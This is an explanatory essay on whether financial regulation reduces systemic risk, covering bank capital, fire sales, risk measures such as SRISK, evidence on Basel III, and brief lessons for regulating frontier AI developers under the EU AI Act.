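# Does regulation reduce systemic risk? Evidence from finance and its lessons for advanced AI

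## What is systemic risk, and what can a regulator do about it?

Systemic risk is the risk that trouble at one or a few firms spreads and damages a whole system or the wider public. The term comes mostly from finance. When a restaurant fails, its owners lose their money and its staff lose their jobs, but the restaurant across the street gains customers. If a large bank fails, other banks may fail too, and people who never dealt with any of them may lose their jobs. Governments therefore watch banks far more closely than restaurants, and they apply similar reasoning to nuclear power stations and airlines. More recently, lawmakers and researchers have asked whether the same methods would work on frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

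In finance, systemic risk usually means a risk of disruption to financial services that arises from damage to all or part of the financial system and could seriously harm the real economy (the businesses and households outside finance). This definition comes from *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009), by staff of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and the Financial Stability Board (FSB). Under it, a fall in share prices that makes people poorer does not count unless it also weakens banks so much that they cut back lending.

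The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Financial Services* (2023) lists four kinds of systemic risk identified by Daniel Tarullo, a former governor of the Federal Reserve (the US central bank). One firm's failure can cause crippling losses for the firms it dealt with. Forced sales can push down prices for everyone who holds the same assets. Depositors or investors can pull their money from a whole class of institutions at once. Shared infrastructure that a market needs can stop working. Measuring how much systemic risk any one firm creates is much harder than describing the risk.

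### Why a well-run firm still takes too much risk

An externality is a cost that a firm's decision imposes on people who have no say in it and receive nothing for it. Factory smoke is the textbook case. In banking, the externality is a slightly higher chance of a crisis. According to IMF, BIS and FSB staff, every institution has an incentive to manage its own balance of risk and return, but much less incentive to consider how its risk-taking affects the system. This can cause trouble even when bankers are honest and competent, because a careful bank counts its losses only up to the point where its owners have nothing left.

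Under company law, shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose no more than they put in. Suppose a bank's owners have 4 at stake, and the bank can place a bet with even odds of gaining 10 or losing 12. The bet loses 1 on average, so nobody risking only their own money should take it. But the shareholders gain 10 if it succeeds and lose only 4 if it fails, an average gain of 3. The other 8 of the loss falls on whoever lent to the bank. If the owners had 12 at stake, they would bear the whole loss and turn the bet down.

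Lenders who expected to lose that 8 would charge more or refuse to lend. Governments weaken this check when they insure deposits. *A Macroprudential Approach to Financial Regulation* (Hanson, Kashyap and Stein, 2011) explains that deposit insurance usefully prevents runs but also gives managers an incentive to take excessive risks, because the taxpayer covers the losses. If a bank is very large, even its uninsured lenders may expect a rescue. Economists call it moral hazard when someone takes more risk because others will bear part of the loss.

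Competition also discourages caution. *The Fundamental Principles of Financial Regulation* (Brunnermeier, Crockett and colleagues, 2009) observes that in a boom, stock market investors penalize banks that borrow less than their rivals. A cautious bank is at a disadvantage every year until the crash, and it benefits then only if its shareholders have kept the same managers.

### Two banks and one loss

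Bank capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners and absorbs losses before creditors lose anything. Because capital is a source of funding rather than an asset, Farag, Harland and Nixon (2013), in *Bank capital and liquidity*, warn that it is misleading to say a bank "holds" capital or "sets it aside". Leverage is assets divided by capital. The higher a bank's leverage, the smaller the percentage loss on its assets that would make it insolvent.

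Take two banks that each own 100 of the same loans and mortgage securities. Each loses 5.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Assets at the start | 100 | 100 |
| Debt, including deposits | 96 | 90 |
| Capital | 4 | 10 |
| Leverage | 25 | 10 |
| Capital after a loss of 5 | −1 (insolvent) | 5 |
| Capital after prices fall a further 4% | – | 1.2 |

After the first loss, Bank A owns 95 and owes 96, so it has failed. Bank B also owns 95 but owes only 90, so it stays in business, though its owners have lost money.

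Bank A's creditors then want their money, and whoever runs the bank has to sell its assets quickly. Bank Underground's *Measuring banking resilience to adverse outcomes* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, defines a fire sale as a forced, rapid sale at prices significantly below fundamental value. Suppose Bank A's fire sale pushes the market price down by 4 percent. Bank B holds the same securities, so it loses another 3.8 and has 1.2 of capital left against 91.2 of assets. A fall of 5.3 percent would have wiped out its capital. Bank B's leverage has gone from 10 to 76, although it has made no new decision.

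If Bank A had also started with 10 of capital, it would have survived the first loss and had far less reason to sell. Its thin capital therefore harmed Bank B, and Bank A had no reason to take that harm into account. Hanson, Kashyap and Stein make this argument in general form and stress that it does not depend on deposit insurance. A government could in principle cure moral hazard by withdrawing its guarantees, but the damage from fire sales would remain.

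Falling prices are not normally a social loss, since the buyer gains what the seller loses. They are a loss here because banks borrow against the assets they own, so a lower price also cuts what they can borrow. The harm then reaches people outside finance. If a mortgage security is cheap enough to return 20 percent a year, a bank with money to spare will want close to 20 percent on a new loan too. Credit becomes more expensive for businesses, so they invest and hire less.

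Shareholders of a weakened bank prefer to shrink it rather than raise new capital from investors, because much of the new money would go to making the existing creditors whole. Economists call this problem debt overhang.

### The crisis of 2007 to 2009

The crisis began in early 2007 in the US market for subprime mortgages, home loans to borrowers with weak credit. By that November it had brought down its first firm, the British mortgage lender Northern Rock, and in September 2008 the American investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. According to the Congressional Research Service, firms at the height of the panic were unwilling to make even routine transactions, and stability returned only after the Federal Reserve and Congress intervened on a large scale. US unemployment reached 10 percent. In *Deregulating in a Financial Boom* (2026), Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, puts the government's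 direct outlays at about $650 billion, or 4.5 percent of a year's GDP. He adds that the final cost was much smaller, but only because the rescue was so large. Brunnermeier and colleagues point out that highly regulated institutions in regulated countries were at the heart of the crisis.

### The regulator's tools

Several US agencies share the work. The Federal Reserve, or Fed, oversees the companies that own banks and sets extra requirements for the largest. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and handles failed banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) licenses and supervises national banks, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees securities markets, brokers and investment funds. Internationally, central banks and bank regulators agree on minimum standards through the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. The current standards,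 Basel III, become binding on banks only when national authorities write them into their own rules.

The tools themselves are fairly few, and most of them exist in some form outside banking.

- A licence lets an authority decide who may enter a business. Withdrawing it is a severe threat, and for that reason a hard one to use on a firm that millions of people depend on.
- A fixed limit is a number or a ban that applies to every firm in a class. Hanson, Kashyap and Stein show how a capital requirement might come about: if there is a 99.5 percent chance that a bank's assets will lose no more than 6 percent in a quarter, then 6 of capital per 100 of assets keeps the chance of failure in that quarter to 0.5 percent. Actual rules multiply each asset by a risk weight, which is higher for riskier assets. Since the weights can be wrong, regulators add a cruder check, the leverage ratio, which the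 Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* defines as capital divided by a gross measure of the bank's exposures.
- Supervision is continuing oversight by officials who may see confidential information and use judgement in demanding changes. Examiners, the officials who inspect a bank and rate its condition, do much of this work.
- Disclosure rules make a firm publish facts about itself, so that investors and customers can react. They help only if somebody does react, and Brunnermeier and colleagues argue that market discipline fails in booms.
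- Liability makes a firm pay the people it harms. It brings the externality back to the firm that caused it, but only as far as the firm's money goes. A court cannot collect 12 from a company that has 4.
- Orderly closure means that an authority takes over a failing firm and winds it down without letting it drag others along. The FDIC does this for banks. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US reform after the crisis, created a similar procedure for other financial firms, which nobody had yet used by January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service. The largest banks must also write "living wills", plans for their own closure.
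- Self-regulation under government oversight leaves the writing and enforcing of rules to a private body, a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), while a government agency watches over that body. American stockbrokers work under such an arrangement, with the SEC as the overseer.

### Rules and judgement

Regulation and supervision are different, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Regulation sets public rules that apply to every firm in a class, so a bank knows in advance what it must do. A supervisor can tell a bank's managers that they have no credible plan for a rise in interest rates, even if the bank satisfies every rule.

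The Fed's own handbook describes supervision more modestly, as making sure that banks comply with the rules. Conti-Brown and Vanatta (2025), in *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision*, think this is a mistake. On their reading of American history, supervisors have exercised discretion for more than 160 years, mostly in secret, because the government has in effect promised to back the financial system and wants a say in the risks it may have to pay for. Critics object to this discretion. Randal Quarles, then a Fed governor, said in 2020 that discretionary supervision "sits uncomfortably with the responsibilities of government in a democracy". An examiner's private opinion is much harder for a bank to challenge than a rule it can read and contest in court.

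Conti-Brown and Vanatta make a good case that supervision involves more than checking compliance. But the discretion it gives officials may not make anyone safer, because they can choose not to act. Brunnermeier and colleagues note that supervisors had plenty of discretion before 2007 but found it hard to use while lenders, borrowers and politicians were all enjoying the boom. For that reason, they want regulators to rely more on rules. Industry influence over the regulator, known as regulatory capture, can weaken both rules and discretion. Supervisors can also start using their discretion less without much public notice. According to Barr, the number of outstanding "matters requiring attention", the formal notices in which examiners tell a bank to fix something, fell by roughly half at the largest US banks between 2024 and the end of 2025. Barr, who voted against the recent loosening, interprets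 the fall as a weakening of supervision, but the count alone doesn't show whether examiners dropped serious demands or trivial ones.

### Each firm, or all of them together

Regulators also have to choose what to look at. Microprudential regulation aims to keep individual firms from failing, while macroprudential regulation aims to keep the system as a whole stable. Preventing individual failures does not guarantee a stable system, even though one might expect a system of safe banks to be safe.

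Hanson, Kashyap and Stein show why it may not be. A bank has 100 of assets and 6 of capital, and loses 2. To get back to a capital ratio of 6 percent, it can raise 2 from investors or shrink its assets to 66.67. A regulator concerned only with this bank has no reason to prefer either course, because both make the bank as safe as before. That indifference is reasonable if no other bank is in trouble, because healthier rivals will take over its lending. But shrinking means shedding more than 31 of assets to repair a loss of 2. When most banks do this in the same month, each acting prudently and with a regulator's encouragement, few buyers remain, and the result is the fire sale that nearly caused Bank B to fail.

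A regulator who looks at the whole system would therefore push troubled banks to raise new capital instead of shrinking. Brunnermeier and colleagues would also raise capital requirements when credit is growing fast, relax them after the boom ends, and set stricter requirements for the firms whose failure would hurt others most.

Kress and Zhang (2024), in *The Macroprudential Myth*, doubt officials' common claim that they moved to this wider view after 2008. The record of the Financial Stability Oversight Council, the US body with the broadest remit, gives them some support. The Dodd-Frank Act created the council, a committee of regulators under the Treasury Secretary, to spot threats to the whole system. It can generally recommend action but cannot write rules itself. By the start of 2023, the Congressional Research Service reports, the council had used its formal power to recommend action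 to a member agency only once. It had also designated four large financial firms other than banks for stricter oversight by the Fed, but all four had since been released from that designation, one of them by winning in court.

### Why people now ask this about AI

AI resembles finance in a few ways. A small number of companies build the most capable models, they change their products quickly, and a serious failure could hurt people who never bought anything from them. *Managing Systemic Risks in Tech*, a 2023 article in the business school publication INSEAD Knowledge, drew the same parallel and added that executives in both industries rely on opaque mathematical models they barely understand, and that boards and regulators understand them even less. The article also acknowledges a large difference, which is that financial regulators have long records of past crises to learn from while AI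 regulators have almost none.

The European Union's AI Act, one of the first AI laws in force, uses "systemic risk" in its own sense. Article 3 ties the term to the most advanced general-purpose models. It covers risks that can spread "at scale across the value chain" and that have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A single model that helped many people make a dangerous pathogen could pose a systemic risk under the Act even if no AI company failed.

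Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, contrasts systemic risk in finance with systemic risk under the Act. In finance, the term refers to failures that start within a network of connected institutions and cascade through it, a process well documented in the crisis of 2007 to 2009. The Act's definition also includes harm that arises from a model's interaction with society, and Carey calls such risks speculative and diffuse. This makes them hard to measure, and the legal test reflects that difficulty. Article 51 presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. That threshold measures the computing used to train the model, whereas a bank's capital ratio measures how large a loss the bank can take before somebody else has to pay.

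## How can anyone tell whether regulation worked?

Suppose a country has a banking crisis once every 25 years on average, and a reform halves the chance of one in any given year. The chance of a decade without a crisis is then about 82 percent with the reform and 66 percent without it, so a quiet decade is only weak evidence that the reform worked. Waiting longer helps only a little, because the banks and the rules will both have changed by the time there have been enough crises to compare.

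Researchers can study more crises by comparing many countries, but governments often adopt strict rules because their banks are already risky. Suppose risky countries have a 20 percent chance of a crisis and safe ones have a 5 percent chance. The risky countries then adopt a rule that halves their chance to 10 percent. Crises will still be twice as common under the strict rule, so anyone comparing the two groups could conclude that the rule made crises more likely. This mistake is called reverse causation, because the high risk was actually the reason for the rule.

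A prevented crisis also leaves no record, because a bank that a regulator saved from failure looks the same afterwards as one that was never in danger. The costs of a rule are easier to see, since businesses that can't get loans will complain. Every study of regulation therefore depends on an estimate of what would have happened without the rule, and some methods of estimating this are much better than others.

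### Three measures of risk

Since crises are so rare, many researchers measure how close banks are to trouble instead. The Z-score does this for a single bank:

Z = (average return on assets + capital ÷ assets) ÷ standard deviation of return on assets

The standard deviation measures how much the return typically varies from year to year. Bank A and Bank B from the earlier example have capital of 4 and 10 percent of assets. If both earn an average of 1 percent a year with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, Bank A's Z-score is 5 and Bank B's is 11. Bank A's return would have to fall five standard deviations below average to wipe out its capital. A higher score means a safer bank, at least judging by past returns. But a few calm years can halve the standard deviation, which would raise Bank A's score to 10 without any new capital.

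The Z-score does not account for what is happening to other banks. Marginal expected shortfall (MES) is a bank's average share return on the stock market's worst days. *Bank regulation and systemic risk* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses the worst 5 percent of days, which is 12 or 13 days in a normal trading year. If a bank's shares lose 3 percent on average on those days, its MES is usually reported as 3 percent rather than −3 percent, so that a higher number means more risk.

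A tiny bank and a giant one can have the same MES, as can a bank with little debt and a bank with a great deal. Brownlees and Engle (2017), in *SRISK*, add size and debt. Their measure, SRISK, is the amount of capital a firm could expect to be short of after a severe fall in the market:

SRISK = k × debt − (1 − k) × (1 − LRMES) × equity

- k is the share of its assets that the bank ought to fund with capital, here 8 percent.
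- Debt is what the bank owes, at the value in its accounts.
- Equity is the current stock market value of the bank's shares.
- LRMES, or long-run marginal expected shortfall, is the fraction of that market value the shares would be expected to lose in the market fall.

Brownlees and Engle define the severe fall as 10 percent in a month. V-Lab, a New York University website that publishes SRISK figures, uses 40 percent in six months.

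A bank with debt of 950, equity of 50 and an LRMES of 40 percent loses 40 percent of its share value in the crisis, which leaves equity of 30. Under the formula's assumption that the bank can't renegotiate its debt, it still owes 950, so its assets are worth 980. It should have 8 percent of that in capital, or 78.4, so its shortfall is 48.4. The formula gives the same result: 0.08 × 950 − 0.92 × 0.6 × 50 = 76 − 27.6 = 48.4.

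Most of this shortfall exists before the crisis. With assets of 1,000, the bank should already have 80 of capital, but it has 50, which leaves a gap of 30. The crisis adds another 18.4.

Brownlees and Engle estimate the capital shortfall of the whole financial system by adding up the shortfalls of individual firms. They leave out firms with surpluses because spare capital at one bank is unlikely to reach a failing one in a crisis. They describe the total as roughly what a government would have to pay for a bailout.

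The answer is sensitive to k. V-Lab sets it at 5.5 percent for European firms because accounting standards differ, and at that value the bank in the example would be short by 23.9, about half as much. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2020) argue that SRISK is also generally too low, because it counts surpluses as negative shortfalls. A bank equally likely to have a shortfall of 10 or a surplus of 10 would score zero, even though someone would have to cover the shortfall if it occurred.

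### Calm markets before the crash

MES and SRISK both depend on share prices, which were calm in the years before 2008. Calm prices can make a bank look safer even when its debt hasn't changed. Suppose that, in a boom, investors value the same bank's shares at 100 instead of 50, and the shares have been so steady that LRMES is 20 percent. SRISK then falls from 48.4 to 2.4, although the bank owes as much as before.

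Brownlees and Engle see market prices as a strength because they reflect investors' expectations, whereas accounts mostly record the past. Their results for large US financial firms partly support this view, though SRISK was better at identifying weak firms than at warning when trouble would come. As early as the first quarter of 2005, it ranked Lehman Brothers, Bear Stearns, Morgan Stanley and the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac among the top contributors to systemic risk. Rises in total SRISK also helped to predict falling industrial production and rising unemployment up to a year ahead. But the total showed the system's capital eroding only from July 2007, months after the subprime market had started to break down.

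A deeper problem is that share prices can miss harm to the public. MES measures how much a bank's shareholders lose when the market falls, but a bank can do a lot of damage that its shareholders don't bear. If investors expect the government to rescue a bank, its shares may hold up better in a panic, making the bank look safer. MES also excludes banks without listed shares.

### What the cross-country studies found

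*Bank Regulation and Supervision* (Barth, Caprio and Levine, 2002; journal version 2004) surveyed regulators in 107 countries about their rules, mostly as they stood in 1999, then checked which countries had suffered a major banking crisis. *Basel Core Principles and bank soundness* (Demirguc-Kunt and Detragiache, 2011) looked at how well countries complied with the Basel Committee's minimum standards for supervision. Chen and colleagues compared answers from later rounds of the Barth survey with banks' marginal expected shortfall (MES) between 2001 and 2013.

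| Study | Sample | Measure of risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barth and colleagues | 40 to 52 countries, depending on the calculation | Major banking crisis in the late 1980s or 1990s | More crises where rules limited banks' activities; no reliable link with capital rules; no link with supervisors' powers |
| Demirguc-Kunt and Detragiache | Over 3,000 banks in 86 countries | Z-scores of single banks and of whole banking systems | No reliable link with compliance |
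| Chen and colleagues | 6,305 yearly observations of banks in 65 countries, without the US and UK | MES | Higher risk where rules limited activities, were stricter on start-up capital or gave supervisors stronger powers to act early |

The benefits of regulation can't be observed directly, and the studies conflict. Barth and colleagues found no visible effect of stronger supervisory powers on the number of crises, but Chen and colleagues link powers of early intervention to higher risk. The two studies agree about limits on banks' activities, but both rely on the same family of surveys, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

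Barth and colleagues also found more crises in countries with generous deposit insurance, as moral hazard theory predicts. They calculated that cutting Mexico's generous scheme back to the average would be associated with a 12-percentage-point fall in the probability of a crisis. Neither strict capital rules nor powerful supervisors weakened this link, although supporters of deposit insurance usually count on them to do so.

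The association that Chen and colleagues report is fairly small. A country a quarter of the way from the top of their strictness index had an MES about 0.12 higher than one a quarter of the way from the bottom, against an average of 0.99. The index also uses an unusual definition of "strict", because its capital measure records whether officials check where a new bank's capital came from and whether it may include borrowed money, but not how much capital banks must have. The link between regulation and risk was weaker at banks with more capital, so the study gives no reason to want banks to have less. The surveys also record supervisors' legal powers, which may be very different from what supervisors do with them.

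### Two explanations for the same pattern

Reverse causation could produce much of this. To check, Barth and colleagues looked up the limits on bank activities that each country had in force before its crisis. Most countries had not changed their limits since then, and nearly all of those that did had loosened them after the crisis, so the crises probably did not cause the limits. But a government could still have imposed limits long before a crisis because its banks already looked fragile.

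Chen and colleagues are more exposed to the problem because they use answers from a 2011 survey for every year from 2009 to 2013. A government that tightened its rules in 2010 in response to the crisis would count as strict in 2009, when its banks were still in crisis. To get around reverse causation, they use each country's distance from the equator to predict how strict its rules are, assuming that geography shaped national institutions but has no direct effect on bank risk. This approach is hard to accept because latitude is correlated with wealth and many other things, and it can't explain why a country's rules changed from one year to the next.

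The rules may also really have raised systemic risk. If the law keeps banks out of insurance, securities and property, they tend to hold similar loans. Each bank may be simpler and easier to supervise, but they will all lose money on the same days, which makes a fire sale more likely. Chen and colleagues favour this explanation for the effect of limits on activities. They also suggest that strict rules make it harder for banks to raise capital when the whole system is short of it. Even so, they say their results concern how regulation is designed and are not an argument against having it.

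A harmless rule adopted by worried governments can leave the same pattern in the data as a harmful rule that makes banks more alike. Adding more countries to the data will not help researchers tell the two apart.

### Comparing similar firms

A natural experiment is an event that changes regulation for some firms but not for similar ones, for reasons unrelated to their risk. Suppose a supervisor closes a regional office to save on rent, and nearby banks get fewer inspections. Their bad loans rise from 4 to 7 percent of lending. At similar banks with the usual inspections, bad loans rise from 4 to 5 percent. That 1-point rise reflects a weaker economy that affected all the banks, so the best estimate of the effect of fewer inspections is the remaining 2 points.

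This comparison works only if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Researchers can't prove that, but they can check whether the groups did so in earlier years. The inspections were cut for reasons unrelated to the banks' condition, which is the comparison's crucial advantage. Barth and colleagues called for evidence from individual banks that could better show which way causation ran. Examinations of American savings banks have since supplied some, and safety agencies that choose workplaces to inspect at random come even closer to a laboratory trial.

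Not every rule change makes a good natural experiment. Chen and colleagues treat the arrival of Basel II, the international bank rules that preceded Basel III, as something like one, because countries adopted it at different times. Australia did so in 2005, and Japan, Brazil and others followed in 2007. MES was 0.28 higher a year after adoption and 1.0 higher after six years, with no clear trend beforehand. But governments chose their own dates, and those that adopted Basel II in 2007 did so just before the worst financial crisis in decades. The calculation removes the effect of anything that hit all countries equally in a given year, but the crisis hit some countries much harder than others. An increase as large as the average MES in the whole sample seems more likely to come from the crisis than from the new rules.

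### From one bank to the system

Even a perfect natural experiment measures the difference between two groups of firms, but the public cares about the total across all firms. Suppose a new rule makes one bank cut its risky lending by 10, and its customers move to a bank that the rule doesn't cover, where risky lending rises by 10. A researcher who compares the two banks will find a difference of 20 and may report a large success, though total risky lending hasn't changed.

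The comparison can also make a rule look less useful than it is. If stricter capital requirements had prevented Bank A from failing, Bank B would have avoided the fire sale too. Because Bank B is in the comparison group, its gain would reduce the rule's measured benefit. The comparison also misses anything that affects both groups equally, such as a general belief that the government will rescue failing banks.

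A finding that inspections made some banks safer is good evidence about those banks, but only a first step towards a claim about the financial system. Researchers also need to check whether total risky lending fell or only moved to other lenders, and whether the safer banks now own the same assets as each other.

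## Do capital requirements make banking crises rarer or milder?

The evidence that bank capital makes crises milder is stronger than the evidence that it makes them rarer. This is awkward for regulators, who usually defend capital requirements as a way to prevent crises. It matters less for whether the requirements are worth having, because making a crisis less damaging can be worth as much as occasionally avoiding one.

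### How the requirement works

A risk-weighted capital requirement gives safe assets less weight than risky ones. Bank C has assets of 100. The weights here are round numbers close to those regulators use.

| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and government bonds | 20 | 0% | 0 |
| Home mortgages | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| Business loans | 40 | 100% | 40 |
| Total | 100 | | 60 |

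Under Basel III, a bank needs common equity (mainly shareholders' money and profits it has kept) of at least 4.5 percent of its risk-weighted assets, plus a buffer of 2.5 percent, for a total of 7 percent. Bank C has assets of 100 and risk-weighted assets of 60, so it needs 4.2 of common equity (7 percent of 60). The requirement therefore allows Bank C to have assets worth almost 24 times its common equity.

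The world's most systemically important banks must hold extra capital, a surcharge of 1 to 3.5 percent of risk-weighted assets, because they create a larger externality. If Bank C were one of them, a 2 percent surcharge would raise its capital requirement from 4.2 to 5.4.

The Basel Committee's *Evaluation of the impact and efficacy of the Basel III reforms* (2022) explains that Basel II let banks count some instruments as capital that turned out not to absorb losses while the bank was still open, and had nothing to stop banks from building up excessive leverage. Basel III tightened the definition of capital and added a minimum leverage ratio of 3 percent. Both this ratio and a separate risk-weighted minimum use Tier 1 capital, which is common equity plus certain bonds that convert into shares or lose their value when a bank is in trouble.

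Suppose Bank C swaps 30 of its business loans for government bonds. Its risk-weighted assets fall to 30, and its Tier 1 requirement, which is 8.5 percent of those assets including the buffer, falls to 2.55. The leverage ratio, which ignores risk weights, still requires 3. This gives a bank with very safe assets a reason to swap some for riskier ones, since doing so would not increase the capital it needs.

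Basel III also requires banks to have enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. A separate rule requires the largest banks to issue extra debt that the authorities can turn into capital if a bank fails.

### Crises since 1870

Jorda, Richter and colleagues (2021), in *Bank Capital Redux*, collected data on banks' balance sheets in 17 countries since 1870. They found no association between higher capital and a lower risk of a banking crisis. A 2017 version of the paper reported that rapid growth in lending was a better warning sign.

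Countries whose banks had more capital before a crisis recovered from it faster. Barr, citing this research, attributes the faster recovery to a stronger rebound in lending. We would expect this from debt overhang, which makes weakened banks cut their lending.

Reverse causation may explain part of the first result, if investors and regulators insist on more capital where banks look risky. But capital may also be a weak defence against panic. Banks in the late nineteenth century funded a far larger share of their assets with capital than modern banks do, and depositors still ran on them. Most of those depositors had no insurance, though, which limits the comparison with today.

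Economists at the IMF used a different method and reached a more hopeful conclusion. According to Barr, they estimated that capital of 15 to 23 percent of risk-weighted assets would have absorbed banks' losses in most past crises in advanced economies. For Bank C, that would be 9 to 13.8 of capital per 100 of assets, or two to three times its basic requirement. But the calculation takes the losses as given, so it can't show whether banks with that much capital would have made the same loans, or whether their depositors would have stayed calm.

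Barr also cites research on American states in the 1980s. States that deregulated less had smaller lending booms and smaller falls in economic activity and employment in the recession that followed. The states shared a currency and a national government, which makes them easier to compare than 17 countries over 150 years. But the research covers financial deregulation in general, so it doesn't isolate the effect of capital.

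### Did Basel III make banks safer?

Between 2011 and 2021, average common equity at the banks that the Basel Committee tracks rose from about 7 to about 13 percent of risk-weighted assets. The average leverage ratio, which ignores risk weights, rose from about 3.5 to about 6.5 percent, so the increase doesn't come only from lower risk weights. At the large international banks, retained profits contributed most, followed by sales of new shares.

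To find out how much of the rise in capital ratios was due to the rules, the committee compared banks that started with different amounts of capital. A bank whose ratio was 1 percentage point lower than another's when its government announced the reform raised it by about 0.18 points more over the next five years. This would happen if the rules pushed the weakest banks hardest, but also if some banks had just had an unusually bad year and were returning to normal.

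A comparison within Japan is more convincing. Banks that operated internationally had to follow Basel III, while purely domestic banks did not, and the international banks raised their capital ratios by more.

Investors seem to have noticed, because the price of insurance against a bank's default fell further at banks that had started with less capital. After five years, the additional fall was about 0.07 percentage points for each point of capital a bank had lacked. This result rests on only 46 banks, and on average the price never returned to its level before the crisis. Investors had badly underestimated the risk before 2007, so the higher price is not necessarily a bad sign.

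The committee had more trouble showing that the whole system was safer. It used four measures based on share prices, including MES and SRISK, for up to 68 banks. MES and two related measures fell by roughly 45 to 55 percent after governments announced the new capital rules. But once the committee allowed for influences common to all banks in each period, it no longer found a statistically significant effect. It suggests that something other than Basel III may have reduced the risk, or that countries may have announced their reforms too close together for anyone to separate the effect of the reforms from that of other events.

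The period was also easy for banks. Most of the analysis stops in 2019, after years of economic growth and low interest rates. Banks came through the pandemic in 2020 without a crisis, but governments gave their borrowers enormous support. The committee was also evaluating its own rules, although it reports the results that count against them.

The evaluation provides evidence that Basel III led individual banks to hold more capital, and weaker evidence that it lowered systemic risk. It provides very little evidence about how often crises happen, because its data include no crisis like the one in 2008.

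### Are the largest banks still too big to fail?

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) looked at a narrower group of reforms meant to end government rescues of the largest banks: the capital surcharge, extra debt that can absorb losses, closer supervision and new powers to close a failing bank. The FSB (2021) concluded that the reforms had made banks more resilient and easier to close, and had brought net benefits to society. It acknowledges in the preface to its final report that few banks had gone through the new closure procedures, so it had to rely on indirect evidence.

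If the largest banks can borrow at a large discount, that suggests lenders still expect them to be rescued. The consultation draft of the Financial Stability Board's *Evaluation of the effects of too-big-to-fail reforms* (2020) reported that this discount had shrunk since 2012 but was still at least as large as before the crisis. The discount tended to be smaller in countries that had gone further with the reforms. The draft warned that the pre-crisis figures may be a poor benchmark because markets were mispricing risk at the time. Even so, these results are hard to read as proof that lenders had stopped expecting rescues.

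Closing one of these banks would also be very difficult. On average, each had more than a thousand subsidiaries in more than 40 jurisdictions. When Credit Suisse was failing in March 2023, the Swiss authorities had a plan for closing it, but they instead arranged a takeover by UBS with public support.

Hellwig (2021), in *Twelve Years after the Financial Crisis*, criticizes the draft for treating capital mainly as a way to avoid bankruptcy and discourage excessive risk. Hellwig points out that a bank with plenty of capital also has less need to sell assets after a loss and can lend more steadily. These benefits reach people who have no dealings with the bank, and they could help explain the faster recoveries that Jorda and colleagues found. An evaluation that omits these benefits will probably underestimate the value of capital.

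### What happens to lending?

Suppose Bank C has 4.2 of capital, or 7 percent of its risk-weighted assets, and its regulator requires 9 percent. The bank can raise 1.2 from investors or call in 13.3 of business loans. Because of debt overhang, a weak bank's shareholders will often prefer to call in the loans.

In 2011, during the euro area's debt crisis, the European Banking Authority told a group of banks to raise their capital ratios to 9 percent by June 2012. It picked the banks by their share of their national market, so a bank in a small country could be on the list while a similar one in a large country was not. Reint Gropp, Thomas Mosk, Steven Ongena and Carlo Wix used this difference as a natural experiment. They found that the chosen banks raised their ratios by cutting risk-weighted assets rather than raising new capital. The banks lent less to companies and households, and companies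 that depended on them for credit grew and invested less.

Basel III took effect over several years, mostly while the economy was growing. The Basel Committee found some sign that banks that started with less capital increased their lending more slowly, but the result wasn't robust, and total lending grew in most countries. The two cases suggest that timing matters a great deal, so a regulator who wants more capital should ask for it before a crisis. Once a crisis has begun, the regulator can set the target as an amount of money instead of a ratio, so that a bank can't meet it by cutting lending.

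Some governments limit borrowing directly. Under a loan-to-value limit of 80 percent, someone buying a house for 100 can borrow at most 80, so the price can fall by a fifth before the house is worth less than the loan. A related rule caps debt payments as a share of the borrower's income. Eugenio Cerutti, Stijn Claessens and Luc Laeven studied these limits and similar policies in 119 countries between 2000 and 2013. Countries that used them more tended to have slower growth in credit, especially to households. The link was weaker in countries with large, open financial systems. Heavier use was also associated with more borrowing from abroad, which suggests that some borrowers were avoiding the rules.

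Lending booms often come before crises, so limits of this kind may do more than capital requirements to make crises rarer. But the three economists measured credit, so the idea that slower credit growth leads to fewer crises is an inference.

### Is it worth the cost?

Suppose a rule cuts the yearly chance of a crisis by 1 percentage point, and a crisis costs 60 percent of a year's GDP. The expected gain is 0.01 × 60, or 0.6 percent of GDP a year. If the rule also lowers GDP by 0.3 percent a year by making loans more expensive, it is still worth having. If a crisis costs only 20 percent of GDP, the expected gain is 0.2 percent and the rule does more harm than good.

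Both figures for the loss are realistic. Barr cites an official study, done while regulators were designing Basel III, that put the total loss at 20 to 60 percent of GDP. The total depends heavily on how long the damage lasts. An economy that produces 4 percent less than it otherwise would for five years loses 20 percent of a year's GDP, and one that produces 6 percent less for ten years loses 60 percent.

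A rule can pass this test even if it prevents no crises. Suppose the chance of a crisis is 4 percent each year, and more capital leaves that chance unchanged but reduces the loss from a crisis from 60 to 45 percent of GDP. The expected gain is 0.04 × 15, or again 0.6 percent of GDP a year. So the findings of Jorda and colleagues are compatible with a strong case for capital requirements, provided that capital caused the faster recoveries they found.

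The costs of capital requirements are just as disputed. Bankers argue that capital is expensive because shareholders want a higher return than lenders do. Suppose a bank has $5 of capital, on which shareholders expect 12 percent, and $95 of debt at 4 percent. Its funding costs $0.60 + $3.80 = $4.40 a year. If it must have $10 of capital and $90 of debt, and nothing else changes, the cost rises to $1.20 + $3.60 = $4.80, and its borrowers will probably pay most of the difference.

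Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig replied to this argument in their book *The Bankers' New Clothes* (2013). Shareholders want 12 percent because a bank with so little capital is risky to own. If its capital doubles, the same loss on its assets takes half as large a share of their money, so they should accept a lower return. If they accept 8 percent, the bank's funding costs 0.8 + 3.6 = 4.4, the same as before.

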